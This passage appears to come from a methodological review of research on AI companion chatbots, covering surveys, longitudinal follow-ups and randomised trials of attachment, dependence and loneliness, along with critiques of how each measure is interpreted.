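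Shared wording can also hide a negative relation between two measures. In the Character.AI survey, people reported how many friends and relatives they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. On the intensity scale, they answered almost the same question about chatbots. Someone who interprets "at ease" loosely would give high answers to both. Intensity had no clear relation to the size of people's social networks (0.01), but the shared wording could have hidden a small negative one.

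Self-selected samples can produce a correlation from nothing. Imagine 400 companion users, divided equally into four groups.

| Group | Users | Answer the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bond, lonely | 100 | 80 |
| Strong bond, not lonely | 100 | 40 |
| Weak bond, lonely | 100 | 40 |
| Weak bond, not lonely | 100 | 40 |

Among all 400 users, loneliness is equally common whether the bond is strong or weak. But lonely people with a strong bond find the subject more interesting and answer more often. Among those who respond, 67% of people with a strong bond are lonely (80 of 120), compared with 50% of people with a weak one (40 of 80). The survey data would show a correlation of 0.17 between bond strength and loneliness. Recruiting from a forum for devoted users could have this effect, and other recruitment patterns could create a negative correlation.

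### Four weeks with a new chatbot

Following people over time shows whether scores last. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, first surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions. They then invited users with verified chat records to talk to Study Bot once a week for four weeks. Study Bot was a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that could refer back to earlier sessions. After each session, participants answered the same questions about Study Bot. There were 110 participants in the first week, then 95, 91 and 84.

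The questions included three dependence subscales adapted from a questionnaire about Facebook addiction. The table gives average scores out of 7.

| Subscale | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Tolerance | 3.80 | 3.72 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Withdrawal | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

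These alphas show that the subscales were reliable within each week, but not that anyone's score was stable from one week to the next. Alpha could be high in both weeks even if a user agreed with every item about missing the bot after a good chat, then disagreed with all of them after a dull chat a week later.

An average can stay steady while individual scores change. Average withdrawal scores stayed within 0.02 points for four weeks, but they would also have done so if half the participants had gone up by two points and the other half had gone down by two. Only test-retest correlations would show whether individual scores were stable.

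The first week's results raise a more serious doubt. After a single conversation with Study Bot, people scored as high on salience as they had for their own companion, and almost as high on tolerance. One salience item is about spending a lot of time thinking about or chatting with the companion, and one tolerance item is about an urge to use it more and more. Neither seems plausible after one chat. Hwang and colleagues think that people carry expectations from one companion to the next. Alternatively, the items may partly measure enthusiasm for AI or a habit of giving high ratings.

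The withdrawal subscale did much better on this test. People expected to be less troubled by losing Study Bot than by losing their own companion, and the gap was still about 0.6 points in the fourth week. Of the three subscales, withdrawal is therefore the most likely to measure something about a particular bond.

Dropout makes the later weeks harder to interpret, because people who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave. Average salience rose from 3.54 in week 2 to 3.86 in week 4, while the sample shrank by 11 people. If those 11 had averaged 2 in week 2, the others would already have averaged 3.74, and most of the rise would have come from losing the 11. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that dropout may exaggerate their results. The study also followed perceptions of a bot built for research, so it can't show how dependence on someone's own companion develops.

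### A year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it more intensively at first also tended to do so later (a standardised coefficient of 0.43, with other differences held equal). Willingness to confide was much less persistent (0.14). Companionship use also persisted (0.49), but the researchers had changed that question from a choice of one purpose to a rating, so this figure isn't a clean measure of stability.

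A follow-up can help establish direction because later well-being can't cause earlier chatting. But after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use, intensity of use at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). They did find a small indirect link (−0.03), in which people who used chatbots intensively at first kept doing so, and those who used them intensively at follow-up had lower well-being. Later use and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so the correlation between them doesn't show which affected the other.

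The figures don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact mainly explained the links with well-being. For intensity, the path through in-person contact was −0.02 and the direct path was −0.06, so contact accounted for about a quarter of the total. The direct path was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it was zero.

Chatbot use and loneliness may influence each other. Moen's article *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), published on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later use. Even this pattern would not prove causation, because a slow change such as a failing marriage could cause both.

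### Making a chatbot warmer

Random assignment resolves the direction of cause and effect, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used it to test what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship, by joking, expressing emotions, talking about itself and showing an interest in the user.

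A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a pattern that makes the model's replies warmer when added to those numbers and colder when subtracted from them. They used it at five strengths, from very formal to very relationship-seeking. Users can talk a chatbot out of instructions to be warm or cold. The vector was harder to use than instructions would have been, but it held up much better against such attempts in tests.

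In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

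| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared before and after only |

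On average, warmth raised liking, attachment and the desire for more AI companionship, though all three peaked with the moderately warm version. Over the month, people came to find the warm versions less engaging and felt less understood by them, yet became sadder when the week's chats ended. These opposite trends are some of the best evidence that attachment to a chatbot differs from liking it, because a questionnaire that measured only general approval could not produce them.

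The gap in engagement shrank partly because people lost interest in the warm versions, but roughly half of the change came from people becoming more engaged with the colder ones.

The rise in sadness should also be interpreted with care, because part of it may reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily growing attachment. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness with the item "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The increase came mainly in the last week, when the conversations were finished for good and the item therefore described a greater loss.

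The researchers treat this sadness as a sign of "wanting". They classed 23% of people as showing signals of dependency because their sadness grew while their liking fell. This figure doesn't estimate how many people were emotionally dependent, because about a quarter would have fallen into this group if both changes had been random and unrelated, and the classification didn't require impaired control or harm. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

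At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had averaged 65.6 on the sadness item, compared with 35.9 for those who did not. Few studies of AI companions compare a bond score with something people do, and this is good evidence of criterion validity for a single question. But the share of people who said goodbye did not differ clearly between the warm and cold versions, partly because many said goodbye even to the coldest one. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

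Four weeks with a warm version of the AI made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with a cold one. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. In the second trial, people who talked about personal matters only once had about the same emotional health a month later as those who did so every weekday, so the daily chats may have failed to help rather than done harm. This comparison is weaker, though, because people were not randomly assigned to the trials. Most participants also did not already use AI companions, and existing users' bonds may have developed over years.

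### Other randomised trials

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a randomised trial from 2025. People who used the chatbot more tended to be more dependent and lonelier. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so this finding, like one from a survey, doesn't show whether heavier use led to dependence and loneliness or the other way round.

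*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Scales that count frequent use as a sign of dependence can therefore mislead, since people can form a habit around something without feeling they have a relationship with it. The finding doesn't show that companions are harmless, because emotional dependence is different from habit.

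SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes another trial, which measured loneliness. Nearly 300 new university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely than the journal group. Someone could evidently enjoy a companion's support every day without becoming less lonely, so a high support score is not evidence that the companion reduces loneliness.

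In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than the others (a coefficient of −0.10) and saw more people in person. Some asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. The participants knew what they had given up, which may have affected their answers, but the difference remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

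Most of these users (84%) used AI most often for productivity, so AI may be able to make people lonelier without any emotional bond. If people with strong bonds also use AI more for everyday tasks, their bond scores could correlate with loneliness even if the bond itself had no effect. A study of bonds and loneliness therefore also needs to measure practical use, preferably from the app's records.
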